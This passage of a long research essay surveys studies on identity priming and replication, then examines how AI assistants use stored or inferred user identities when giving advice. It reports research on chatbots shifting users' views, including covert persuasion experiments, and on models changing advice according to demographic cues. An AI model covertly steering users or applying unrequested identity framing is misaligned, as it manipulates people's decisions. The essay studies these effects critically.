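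The first asked Americans whether they identified "first and foremost" by their nationality, race or ethnicity, religion, gender or occupation. Two months later, only 58% of the 218 people who answered both times chose the same category. Even among those who called their attachment very strong, about a third switched. Identification should change slowly, so either it is less stable than people suppose or the answers partly reflect whatever is on people's minds that day. Some of the switching may also be survey noise. A person who cares equally about religion and work, and picks one at random, would switch half the time without any change in how they see themselves.

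The second survey, of 1,117 Americans, used primes that never named the identity. To prime nationality, interviewers asked people where they were when they heard about the attacks of September 11, 2001, and how likely they thought another large attack was in the next year. These questions raised the share who identified first by nationality from 22% to 30%. Questions about working hours and commuting raised identification by occupation from 36% to 44%, although the evidence for that increase was weaker (p < 0.1).

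Questions on race and ethnicity made white respondents 7 percentage points more likely to identify by race or ethnicity, but made African Americans 27 points less likely to do so. Kuo and Margalit suggest that some people may have absorbed negative stereotypes about the group. A simpler explanation is that African Americans may have felt the questions were meant for somebody else. Two of the four asked how often people spoke a language other than English at home, and most African Americans would have answered "never".

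The third survey, conducted in Georgia in March 2008, connected identity to policy. Interviewers questioned 1,538 people, some of whom first heard a prime. One prime concerned a grave national issue, the separatist regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. A milder one asked about the German coach of the national football team and the new national anthem. Another asked about abortion and a former priest. Everyone then named their main identity and said how they would vote on joining the European Union.

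The questions that changed which identity people named were not the ones that changed their policy views. Among people with no more than a high-school education, the questions about the separatist regions lowered the share who identified by nationality from 64% to 52%, but barely affected support for joining the EU. The questions about football and the anthem had no significant effect on the identity these people named, but raised their support for joining by about 8 percentage points.

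Kuo and Margalit also checked whether the identity people named could account for the effects on policy support. If the football questions had increased support by changing people's main identity, the 8-point effect should have shrunk after they adjusted for that identity, but it was about 9 points. Among more educated people, the same questions reduced support by about 8 points, and the adjustment again made no difference. Kuo and Margalit conclude that the primes must have worked in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention to a particular aspect of EU membership. That is plausible, because a question about hiring a foreign coach might well remind people of what foreigners could bring or take away.

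The evidence is thin, however. None of the effects on support for the EU was significant at the usual 5% level before the adjustment, so it is hard to establish how the primes affected support, if they did at all. The role of education was also inconsistent, since the primes changed the identities of only the more educated people in the United States, while less educated people responded more in Georgia. This could reflect a genuine difference between the countries or chance.

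The measure of identity is also crude. Georgians who already name their nationality first can't rank it any higher after a question about Abkhazia, so the survey could miss a large increase in salience among the people who identify most with the nation. And priming national identity can't pull Georgians towards a national norm about the EU if they don't share one. In 2008, a patriot could have seen membership as protection from Russia or as a loss of independence.

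The Georgian result does not refute the much larger American one. Gennaioli's team changed people's policy views, but the share of people reporting each identity moved by no more than about 2 percentage points. In Georgia, some people reported a different identity and kept their policy views. In both cases, the identity people named was a poor guide to what influenced their answers. An assistant that asks users which role matters most to them and then answers for that role would be relying on the same sort of report.

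### Republicans and the word "conservative"

An identity can also affect a choice when an option is described in words associated with that identity. In *Mistaken Identity*, Morris, Carranza and Fox (2008) made political identities salient by asking about political affiliation before a financial choice instead of afterwards. This made Republicans more likely to choose a gamble or investment labelled "conservative". It did not change the choices of Democrats, or of Republicans who saw the same options without the label.

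When their political identity was salient, Republicans favoured the option labelled "conservative" whether its risk was low or high. They were therefore responding to the word rather than following a norm of caution, even though a conservative investment has little in common with a conservative politician. Asking participants to explain the label before choosing did not weaken the effect, so they probably hadn't just skimmed the description.

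A person's answer under an identity frame may not reflect their values. If an assistant addresses a user as "ambitious about your career" and then calls a new job "the ambitious choice", the user may accept the job because the words match. The assistant could test for this by dropping the label and describing only the hours, salary and duties.

Question order is also a problem for researchers who want to know whether a message affects parents differently. They have to ask who is a parent, and asking before the message may act as a prime. Klar, Leeper and Robison (2019), in *Studying Identities with Experiments*, argue that researchers are often right to ask afterwards, particularly when participants identify as women or as members of minorities. But the surveys in the United States and Georgia show that asking afterwards is risky, because the message may change the identity that people report.

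Asking people about their identity first may change their later answers less than the investment studies suggest. Sheagley and Clifford compared political experiments that measured people's characteristics immediately before the treatment with versions that measured them in an earlier survey, and the estimated effects were similar. They caution against assuming this holds for every study. Still, if routine questions about party or background often changed later answers, the change should have shown up in such comparisons.

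### Asking under two frames in a row

An assistant trying not to steer the user could ask about the job "as a parent" and then "as someone ambitious about your career". Klar's result gives some reason to think the two frames would offset each other. But her participants received both primes before giving one answer, whereas this user would answer the first question before hearing the second.

That first answer can affect the second. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that researchers have often avoided asking the same question twice in one survey, because the first asking might prime people, make them feel they should be consistent or hint at the study's purpose. A user who has just said "no" as a parent may not want to say "yes" a minute later, which would favour whichever role came first. But a user who notices that only the role has changed may take this as a hint that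 the assistant wants a different answer. Putting both roles into one question would avoid these problems, as would varying the order across users if the aim is to study them as a group.

The effects of two identities can cancel out in a group's average even when each member's choice changes. Suppose we extend the weighting model to two identities and give each a weight of 0.25, leaving 0.5 for what the person would choose if identity played no part. The parent norm is 2 extra hours a week and the professional norm is 18. One user would otherwise choose 6 hours and another 14. With both identities salient, the first chooses 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 18 = 8 hours, and the second chooses 12 by the same calculation. Their average is still 10, so an experiment that compared only averages would detect no effect, although each user's choice moved by 2 hours.

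For the effects to cancel, the two norms must also be equally far from what people want. If the professional norm were 16 hours, as in the earlier example, the same two frames would lower the average to 9.5. Frames that sound balanced can therefore still bias choices, and an assistant that doesn't know the user's norms can't correct for this.

An unprompted answer can already lean towards one identity, so it isn't necessarily the right answer, even if the frames do return a user to it. In the control group of *Us vs Them*, people with conflicting loyalties divided mainly along cultural lines before anyone had asked them about enemies. Those who were culturally conservative but economically progressive gave slightly more conservative answers than people with the opposite combination, even on economic issues. Two perfectly balanced frames, one economic and one cultural, would have returned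 these people to answers in which culture already counted for more.

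## What large replications and meta-analyses show

Most of the findings so far come from one research team, and several of the best known were not found again when other researchers repeated the experiment. Because a single failure could be bad luck, researchers have pooled many priming studies to see how often cues work and how strongly. One review of replications by independent teams found an average effect of almost exactly zero, while a review of the wider literature concludes that priming is real and robust. Both reviews leave out questions that openly begin "as a parent".

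### How small studies exaggerate

Both reviews measure effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. Suppose parents who saw a cue would choose to work an average of 8 extra hours a week, parents who saw none would choose 10, and the standard deviation is 5 hours. Then d is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. At that size, a randomly chosen parent who saw no cue would choose more hours than a randomly chosen parent who saw one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the cue had no effect.

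Suppose the true effect is 0.2 and a researcher tests it on 63 people. The estimate will typically be off by about 0.25 in either direction, and it will be statistically significant only if it is 0.5 or more. About one such experiment in eight would produce an estimate that large. If journals published only those experiments, the published effects would average about 0.6, three times the true effect, even if every researcher had been honest.

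Testing many hypotheses makes this worse, because each extra test, like the ten in Benjamin and colleagues' second experiment, could produce a positive result by luck. Identity researchers can also examine many subgroups, such as women, recent immigrants or strong identifiers, and present the one that responded as the one their theory predicted. Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of the claims in a sample of 200 social science papers were statistically significant, which fits a long-documented preference for positive results.

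### Close replications of social priming

*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. A close replication follows the original procedure as exactly as possible. All the findings concerned incidental cues, which people encounter in passing before a task. In one well-known example, people did 13% better on a trivia test after a cue about professors than after one about soccer hooligans.

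The original studies had 63 participants on average, and the replications had 434. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 to 0.14, and only 12 of the 70 replications found a significant effect in the original direction. All 12 came from the 18 replications whose team included an author of the original study. The average d was 0.40 in those 18 and 0.002 in the 52 replications by independent teams, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.03 for the independent teams.

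Zero successes in 52 replications is unremarkable if the effects don't exist. Chance alone would produce one or two successes on average, and there would be roughly a one in four chance of getting none. But if the true effects were all 0.2, a replication with the median sample of 126 people would succeed about one time in five, and 52 failures in a row would be almost impossible.

Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, and the other 11 successes were not preregistered. The successful replications were also smaller, with a median of 60 participants compared with 132 for the rest. A real effect should be easier to detect in a larger sample, so flexible analysis and selective reporting look like a better explanation for the original researchers' successes than their knowledge of how to make the procedures work.

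The review is limited because replicators choose what to retest and may favour findings they already doubt. Mac Giolla and colleagues also left out experiments in which each person sees both the cue and the control, because most of those papers did not report the necessary statistics. More importantly for identity salience, some famous social primes do not involve the participants' own identities. The people in the trivia experiment were neither professors nor hooligans, so under self-categorization theory they would have no reason to follow either group's norms. The review is therefore strong evidence against the idea that whatever is on people's minds influences what they do, but weaker evidence about cues to an identity that people hold.

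### The wider record in social science

The SCORE programme, whose overall results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, provides a baseline. Tyner and colleagues retested claims from 164 papers, most of them unrelated to priming, published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, 10% produced a significant result in the opposite direction, and the rest showed no significant effect. The replication rate for psychology papers was also 49%.

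The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Correlations run from −1 to 1. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%. In an experiment with two equal groups, this is equivalent to d falling from about 0.5 to 0.2.

The typical retest had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size, so weak retests are not a likely explanation. Some decline was inevitable, though, because the programme retested only positive claims, and luck had probably helped some of those. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 definitions of success.

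Priming has a much worse replication record than the studies SCORE retested, although the comparison is rough because SCORE drew its papers at random and retested those for which a study was feasible, while priming researchers chose which studies to retest. Even SCORE's better record is a reason for caution about an identity prime supported by only one published experiment. Benjamin and colleagues' study, for example, failed to replicate in SCORE's retest. Without other information, a reader should give such a finding roughly even odds of replicating and expect the effect to be less than half the published size.

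### A meta-analysis that defends priming

In the 2023 meta-analysis *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues pooled the whole literature, not only the replications. They found 351 studies that compared an incidental cue with a neutral control and measured what people did afterwards. The average effect size was d = 0.37. They then estimated how much selective publication might have inflated it.

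| Estimate from Dai and colleagues | Average d |
|---|---|
| All studies, uncorrected | 0.37 |
| Unpublished results only | 0.26 |
| Correction for small studies, milder version (PEESE) | 0.29 |
| Correction for small studies, stronger version (PET) | 0.15 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 |
| Severe selection for significant positive results | 0.03 |
| Preregistered results only | 0.02 |

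Less precise experiments tend to report larger effects, so the two corrections for small studies fit a line or curve through the results and extend it to a hypothetical study with no sampling error. The two selection estimates are based on the assumption that insignificant results are much less likely to be published. Another method, which also handles several results from the same study, gave an estimate of 0.14 even when significant results were assumed to be 10,000 times as likely to be published as others.

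Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is "a real psychological phenomenon". They prefer the model in which selection favours significant results in either direction, because the literature includes both positive and negative effects. But selection probably favours one direction, since a researcher who predicts that a cue will make people more generous has more use for a significant increase than for a significant decrease. The 0.03 estimate comes from an extreme version of that assumption, so it is better read as a lower limit than as a best guess.

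Researchers who defend cue effects have the most trouble explaining the preregistered results. They reply that there are only 13, mostly from replications, and that replicators can also make choices that hide an effect, citing Bryan and his co-authors' reanalysis of the "be a voter" data. The first point is fair, because 13 results give an imprecise estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.24. But the 52 independent replications support the same conclusion with far more precision. Together, the two reviews suggest that the average incidental cue has little or no effect on behaviour.

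Some cues could still work even if the average one doesn't. In the meta-analysis, results varied much more than chance would explain. Effects were larger for cues about stereotypes (0.44) than for cues about achievement or intelligence (0.30), and larger for socially desirable behaviour (0.45) than for neutral behaviour (0.33). The second difference might arise because people do what they think the experimenter would approve of. But these averages are uncorrected, and the independent replications varied no more than chance would predict, so the variation in the literature may partly reflect how researchers ran and reported their studies.

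One result resembles the finding that cueing an identity affects only people who identify with it. When a cue referred to a behaviour or goal, such as achievement, its effect disappeared or even reversed among people who placed a low value on that behaviour or goal. This did not happen with cues about groups of people, objects or institutions, which are closer to identity primes. Both findings are uncertain because only eight of the 862 effects in the data involved a lowered value.

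### Asian-American women and mathematics

It can be hard to settle whether even one identity prime works. A famous example is the maths experiment in Shih, Pittinsky and Ambady's *Stereotype Susceptibility* (1999), from which Benjamin and colleagues took their questions about family language. According to Begley, in *The Stereotype Trap*, the participants were 46 Harvard undergraduates. Those given the ethnic cue did best, with 54% correct, those given the gender cue did worst, and those given neither came in between. The researchers attributed this to the cues evoking the stereotypes that Asians are good at maths and that women are bad at it.

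With about 15 women in each group, the difference between any two groups was uncertain by roughly 12 percentage points either way. The overall pattern accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. With 46 people, that implies a two-tailed p-value of about 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance.

Gibson, Losee and Vitiello (2014), in *A Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, tested 158 women at six universities in the southeastern United States. The groups ranked in the same order as in the original study, but the differences were not significant. Following their registered plan, they then analysed only the 127 women who knew both stereotypes. Those women got 63% right after the ethnic cue, 55% after neither cue and 51% after the gender cue, a significant difference (p = 0.02).

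That second analysis has a weakness, because most of the women answered the questions about stereotypes after the maths test, so the cue or the test could have influenced who reported knowing them. Moon and Roeder avoided this problem in *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, the retest that found no significant differences, by asking their 139 Berkeley students beforehand. The *Stereotype Susceptibility* entry in FORRT's replication atlas lists only these two retests, and records the first as mixed and Moon and Roeder's as failed.

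Neither retest rules out an effect. Across the two, with more weight on the more precise one, the average advantage of the ethnic cue over the gender cue is a d of about 0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). Among women who knew both stereotypes, it is about 0.41 (0.09 to 0.74). The original finding may be at least partly right, but the second figure depends heavily on the group that Gibson and colleagues selected after the test.

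Even a reliable result would be weak evidence about the user with the job offer, because a cue could lower someone's maths score by making them anxious, without changing what they want.

### Incidental cues and open mention

Mentioning the same identity openly can have a different effect. In Cheryan and Bodenhausen's *When Positive Stereotypes Threaten Intellectual Performance* (2000), Asian-American women who cared about maths answered direct questions about how important their racial identity was to them. They then did worse on a test of quantitative skills, whereas the indirect questions in the 1999 experiment had seemed to help. The direct questions may have made the women worry about living up to the stereotype. This one old experiment needs a retest, but it is a reason not to predict the effects of open mention from results with incidental cues.

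The pooled averages come only from studies that used incidental cues. Dai and colleagues also excluded studies that told people how to behave and studies that measured attitudes or intentions. Their average of 0.37 therefore doesn't cover most of the advertising and political experiments, in which people reported intentions or opinions. It also doesn't cover a user's answer to "as a parent, would you take the job?", because that question names the identity, ties it to the decision and asks only what the user would do.

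Openly mentioning an identity can also act as a reminder or a hint, so a larger effect would be less surprising than one from an incidental cue, but harder to attribute to salience. Open mention doesn't reliably have a strong effect, as the large voting experiments showed.

### What defenders say about the failures

Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated 13 psychology experiments, failed to reproduce a finding that seeing the American flag moved Americans towards Republican views. Ferguson, Carter and Hassin, who reported the original finding, accepted that it did not replicate. They still offered the most specific defence of an identity prime, arguing that the retest differed from their study in ways that matter for an identity.

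Ferguson and her two co-authors pointed out that some of the Many Labs participants were not American and so did not hold the identity. Analysing Americans separately is an easy way to test this objection. They also noted that several of the other tasks mentioned the United States, so American identity may already have been salient, even in the control group, before the flag could have any effect. Many Labs analysed the people who saw the flag task first, but Ferguson and her co-authors considered that group too small to test their current theory. A new experiment with only the flag task would answer this second objection.

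They also argued that the flag's associations had changed between their original study, run in 2009 soon after Barack Obama became president, and the Many Labs replication four years later. Researchers can measure what the flag brings to mind today and predict who will respond, but they can't repeat the study under 2009 conditions to find out whether the first result was a fluke.

Murphy makes a similar case for the research on stereotypes and test scores in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated*. She argues that some failed replications tested people who were not invested in their group identity, or used situations that did not bring the stereotype to mind. Researchers can test both claims if they measure identification well before the experiment and check separately that the cue works. In the two retests of the maths finding, how much the women identified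 with mathematics made no difference. Neither retest reports a measure of how much they identified as Asian or as women.

The claim that an identity must feel relevant can be tested in the same way, but a general appeal to unknown differences between laboratories cannot. Mac Giolla and colleagues observe that such an appeal would require all 52 independent replications to have met some hidden condition that cancelled the effect. They respond to the suggestion that replicators lack the original researchers' skill by noting that more than 160 people worked on those replications.

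Monin and Oppenheimer argue in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* that repeating one scenario in many laboratories shows only whether that scenario works. Their finding replicated well in Many Labs, but when they had earlier tested it in 16 situations, the effect was stronger in some and absent in others. A good test of whether the phrase "as a parent" changes people's choices would likewise use many decisions, including ones about money, holidays and where to live.

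A study of whether a cue's effect depends on how strongly people hold an identity would need far more participants than the original priming studies had. Suppose a cue has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on the half of participants who identify strongly and no effect on the other half. A researcher would need about 3,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, four times as many as would be needed to detect an effect of 0.2 on everyone.

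## AI assistants that mention a user's identity

In most experiments on identity, researchers choose the identity and recruit people who hold it. An AI assistant has to work out each user's identity during the conversation. The user may have just stated it, or the assistant may have stored it from an earlier conversation or inferred it from something else the user wrote. The source affects how likely the assistant is to be wrong and how easily the user can notice and object.

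No published experiment appears to have varied which identity an assistant mentions in its question and then recorded what users chose. Any estimate for the user with the job offer therefore relies on experiments with people and on AI studies that each test something slightly different.

### The job offer in conversation

Suppose the user writes, "I have two small children and I've been offered a better-paid job with longer hours. Should I take it?" The assistant asks what they would want as a parent. The user can see where that description came from, and it is almost certainly true. But the message also mentioned pay, and the user may have brought up the children because they are expensive. The user never said they wanted to decide as a parent. The frame is easy to notice but awkward to reject, because "I'd rather not think about this as a parent" sounds callous even when only a machine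 will read it.

The user answers that they would like more evenings at home but could use the money. The assistant then asks how they would feel about losing sleep, "as someone who values health". Health has not come up in this conversation. The description comes from a note the assistant saved ten months ago, when the user was training for a half-marathon and asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy. They have not run since, so the description is out of date, and they may not remember the request.

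Finally, the assistant asks whether someone so ambitious about their career would regret turning the job down. The user never said they were ambitious. The assistant inferred it from several late-night requests for help with presentations, which the user was preparing for a colleague on sick leave. To correct this, the user has to notice the description in a question about something else and decide that the mistake is worth an extra message.

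### What assistants store

The note about meals resembles one that ChatGPT saved about a real user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about people who donated their chat histories. One participant had asked for cheap meal suggestions that would give them more energy, and ChatGPT saved a memory that they wanted to improve their energy levels through diet.

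About half of the memories contained psychological information, mostly about what people wanted. An assistant could easily turn such notes into phrases like "as someone who values health". Dash and colleagues had a language model judge the memories, and it classed 77% as stated by users or paraphrased from their words, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The weakly supported memories included a note that a user likes Nirvana, based on a request for "bands like Nirvana". Some notes that seemed unsupported may have come from uploaded files that the judge could not see, so ChatGPT probably invented fewer than these figures suggest.

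These ratings do not cover whether a note is still true or ever mattered much to the person, so a note rated faithful to what someone wrote can still mislead. Users also rarely decide what the system keeps. Dash and colleagues detected an explicit request behind only 4% of the memories, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share for 7,051 memory updates.

People can review ChatGPT's memories and delete entries, but someone who doesn't know about the feature won't look. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of people using ChatGPT for software development, one participant learned about the feature during the study and said they would now avoid it for some tasks. Looking may not help much either. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) points out that users who can open a memory store see only its current contents, not what the system discarded or whether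 anything later reinforced an entry. The note about energy would look much the same ten months after the assistant saved it.

In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), users of AI companions objected when a companion returned to something they considered resolved or brought personal information into an unrelated task.

### What assistants infer

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish a memory, which is a fact extracted from what a user wrote, from an inference, which is a conclusion the user never stated. They built a tool that drew inferences from people's ChatGPT histories, and 18 regular users rated 215 of these inferences. The users rated 77% accurate and 7% neutral, leaving about 16% they considered wrong. The tool treated one participant's single request as a habit. Another participant had pasted in a job description, and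 the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about them.

Participants picked half of the inferences because they stood out, and the tool picked the other half for their sensitivity, so the error rate for ordinary inferences could be higher or lower. Participants also saw little use in the system having 23 of the 166 inferences they rated accurate. One used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family. Such a user might not welcome the phrase "as a parent" even if it were true.

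These users could object because the tool showed them each inference. Assistants don't normally list what they have inferred, and people may not dispute a mistake even when they see it. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who believed they were talking to AI argued less and moved further towards the view it expressed, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade it.

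Correcting a description is a bit different from arguing, because a user who says "I'm not ambitious" can expect a better answer. But a user who thinks the assistant won't change its description of them may not correct a mistake.

An assistant can also infer something much more sensitive than ambition. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026), which examined replies to mental health questions, describes a woman who had disclosed only her gender and received a reply focused on an identity she had never mentioned, an error she could at least see and point out.

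### Identities that change the advice

An assistant can take a user's identity into account without mentioning it, so the user has no chance to object. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) found in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* that signs of race, gender and age in a user's writing consistently influenced models' answers about medicine, law, politics, government benefits and salaries.

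Stating an identity openly can have large effects too. *RupeeBias* (2026) tested nine models with questions about pay and prices in the Indian technology sector, using 87 demographic labels for the user. The amounts the models gave differed by an average of 20.2% between prompts that were identical except for the label.

If the same thing happened with parenthood, the assistant might tell a user that £50,000 is a fair salary when they ask as a parent and £60,000 when they ask as a professional. A user who then answered differently would be responding to different information rather than to the frame, although the choice would look frame-dependent from the outside.

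A model's advice can also depend on how it learns the user's identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling the same group in requests for health, salary and legal advice. One was a line of stored memory giving the user's race and gender. The advice did not change consistently across these signals, so testing a model only with stated identities may not show how it responds to stored ones.

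Even the topic of a conversation can stand in for an identity. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that models recommended lower salaries after conversations about job searching, which helps explain why younger users received slightly lower figures on average. Telling the models to ignore the user's characteristics helped only with political questions.

### Stored facts in the wrong place

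Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) wrote the 1,700 questions in *OP-Bench* to test whether assistants overuse stored information about users. Giving models a memory of the user lowered their scores by 26% to 61%. On questions unrelated to the memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without a memory and between 38 and 78 with one, depending on the memory system.

Part of that fall is built into the test, because a model with no stored facts can't bring one up. The questions about moral and social dilemmas are more informative, since a model can side with a user with or without stored facts. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini's score for not siding with the user fell from 83 to between 43 and 51. An assistant with a note that the user values health may similarly lean towards advising them to refuse the job before they mention sleep. The models in this test were small or are now old, so newer assistants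 may do better.

Researchers have had some success in reducing the problem. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted memories by area of life instead of giving the model one long list. This reduced the use of facts from the wrong area by 8.8% on average across seven models. They used *PersistBench* (2026), whose 500 test cases include 100 in which the model should use its memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything it has stored. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had models reason about whether a stored preference was relevant to the request. This resolved 80% of the bad cases they had observed in a commercial assistant.

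Better filtering would keep a user's running habits out of an answer about tax. It would help less with the job offer, because health, children and career are all relevant to the decision. The assistant would still have to choose which to mention.

### How far the wording could move a choice

Some experiments come close to testing this. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people discuss the American defence budget with one of three chatbots. Support for spending fell by 0.44 points on an eight-point scale when the chatbot argued for less, fell by 0.25 when it was neutral, and rose by 0.18 when it argued for more. They conclude that framing an issue in terms of values can change people's preferences. But they told both persuasive chatbots to convince the user and to appeal to the same value, fiscal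 conservatism, so the value can't explain why opinions moved in opposite directions.

They also report that some people moved away from the position of a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs. The evidence is weak. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for less spending, 12 ended up wanting more, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one.

Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, varied identity wording more directly. GPT-4o talked with 658 white Americans about immigrants from Latin America, describing the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as a separate group. A control group discussed technology. Both inclusive versions reduced people's tendency to see immigrants as a separate group by about 0.3 standard deviations. Participants could also sign up to hear from three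 organisations that help immigrants, and the inclusive versions barely affected how many they chose. The average was 0.30 and 0.31 organisations in the two inclusive groups, compared with 0.27 in the control group.

This is a weak test of behaviour because so few people signed up. Still, the pattern resembles that of the large voting experiments, in which the wording affected what people said more than what they did. The chatbot also argued for a way of seeing other people, whereas the assistant with the job question asks users about themselves.

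Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, included a dilemma similar to the job offer: whether to take a promotion or keep more time with one's children. They measured 121 people's values with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers. The first appealed to the person's values and recommended the option those values seemed to favour. The second recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but recommended the other option, arguing, for instance, that extra money is a way to care for one's children.

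When choosing whom to ask for advice, people 40% of the time picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the option they were thought to favour. They picked each of the other advisers about 30% of the time. So "as someone who puts family first" could introduce an argument for either choice, and many people might welcome it in both cases. But participants only chose an adviser and didn't decide what to do about the promotion. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some people may have picked the "opposite" adviser because they agreed with it.

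Tailoring an argument to the listener has had mixed results. *Tailored Truths* (2025) cites an experiment in which models were about 80% more persuasive in debates when they had their opponent's demographic details, and another in which such details made no difference. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) also describes the research as divided. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. Conversations tailored to their values reduced those beliefs, but no more than conversations tailored to the information they needed.

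*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides a rough upper bound on the effect of identity frames, although it did not test them. In its experiment with 3,160 people, one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income moved support by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly whenever the subject came up moved it by 1 point. A few words in a question contain far less argument than a persuasive conversation, so an effect on the job decision close to 21 points would be surprising. The 1-point figure is a poorer guide because 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never encountered its argument, whereas the user sees the assistant's question just as they are deciding.

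Experiments with people suggest that mentioning a user's identity would have a small effect, which would depend on where the assistant got the identity. A user who has just mentioned their children already has them in mind, so "as a parent" can't make parenthood much more salient. A stored or inferred identity is less likely to be on the user's mind, so mentioning it could increase its salience more. But it is also more likely to be out of date or wrong, and identity cues seem to have little effect on people who don't identify with the identity mentioned. These predictions come from surveys and laboratory studies, and nobody has tested them with an assistant.

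A direct test would use real decisions, vary only the wording of the question and record what people did. If 40% of users refused the job after the plain question and 45% after one that mentioned their identity, researchers would need about 1,500 people for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Repeated conversations might change identification as well as salience. In *Bloom* (2025), people who used an AI exercise coach said in interviews that they had come to identify more as active people, and often credited the coach's supportive tone. They had also been exercising, which could have the same effect. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), researchers asked people who had used an AI agent for career reflection how the study had changed how they saw themselves. About two thirds of the answers described no change.

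### Three ways of asking

To learn what a user prefers, an assistant could ask without mentioning an identity, let the user name the identity that matters, or show two identities side by side. Each approach assumes something different about the user.

| Approach | Example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | "What do you want from this decision?" | The user can think of what matters without help, and their surroundings have not already tilted the answer |
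| Let the user name an identity | "Is there a role or value you want to put first here?" | The user knows which identity should count |
| Show two identities | "How does this look to you as a parent, and how does it look as a professional?" | Both identities matter to the user, and no important one is missing |

The plain question assumes the least about who the user is, but it doesn't help someone who has forgotten something important. Participants in *PreCare* (2025), a study of an AI system for planning future medical care, said they might have overlooked relevant knowledge or their own values without its assistants. Most felt more confident with the assistants, but one felt less confident because the assistants had made them realise they didn't fully understand their options. This drop in confidence may have been an improvement, if the earlier confidence was misplaced.

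If users name an identity themselves, the assistant doesn't have to rely on outdated notes or guesses. This requires users to know themselves, though, and in Kuo and Margalit's American survey, 42% of people named a different main identity when asked again two months later. Users may also name the most respectable identity, such as being a parent, because it is easier than saying they want to decide as someone who would like to be rich. The assistant can reduce this pressure by making clear that "none in particular" is an acceptable answer.

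An assistant that mentions two identities shows the user more than one way to look at the job. But the assistant chooses which two, and a user who also cares for an elderly mother may find that neither covers her situation. The two frames also may not cancel out if one identity's norm is much further than the other's from what the user wants.

A more elaborate approach would let people meet AI-generated versions of who they might become. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025) did this using 192 real decisions, including whether to go to law school or start a family. A simulated future self can make an option vivid, but it also includes a prediction of how that option might turn out, which may be wrong.

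An assistant can combine these approaches by asking for a plain answer first and mentioning an identity afterward. The order matters because once the assistant has brought up parenthood, it can no longer get the user's unprompted answer. The experiment for *Why This and Not That?* (2026) followed a similar order. Its 62 participants, who were facing a major life decision, wrote down their thoughts unaided and talked to an AI agent only when they had nothing more to add. Suppose a user first writes that they would take a job for two years and then reconsider, but later, when asked as a parent, says they would refuse it. The user can then compare the two answers and say whether the question about parenthood reminded them of something they had missed.

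## Formal tests for ranking answers given under different frames

A user who refuses the job when asked as a parent but accepts it when asked as a professional has given two sincere answers and can act on only one. Welfare economists face a similar problem. They usually judge what is good for people by what people choose, but people often choose differently when a list is reordered or the default option changes. The economists' tests deal fairly well with frames that confuse people, but less well with two frames that are both clear and accurate. Partly for that reason, some writers try to avoid treating any one frame as authoritative.

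### Menus and frames

In standard theory, a choice depends only on the menu, the set of available options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, make it depend on both a menu A and a frame f, which is information that affects the choice even though it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. In the job example, the menu is always "accept or refuse", and the user picks "refuse" under the parent frame and "accept" under the career frame.

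Salant and Rubinstein describe a type of chooser for whom each frame triggers its own ranking of the options. The user fits this type well, ranking all possible jobs in one order as a parent and in another as a professional. Someone who saw the user under only one frame would think them perfectly consistent.

Salant and Rubinstein warn against treating relevant information as a frame. A matchmaker who picks a different husband for a different woman is not showing a framing effect, because the outcomes are different. This raises a doubt about whether "as a parent" counts as a frame, since having children is relevant to working hours.

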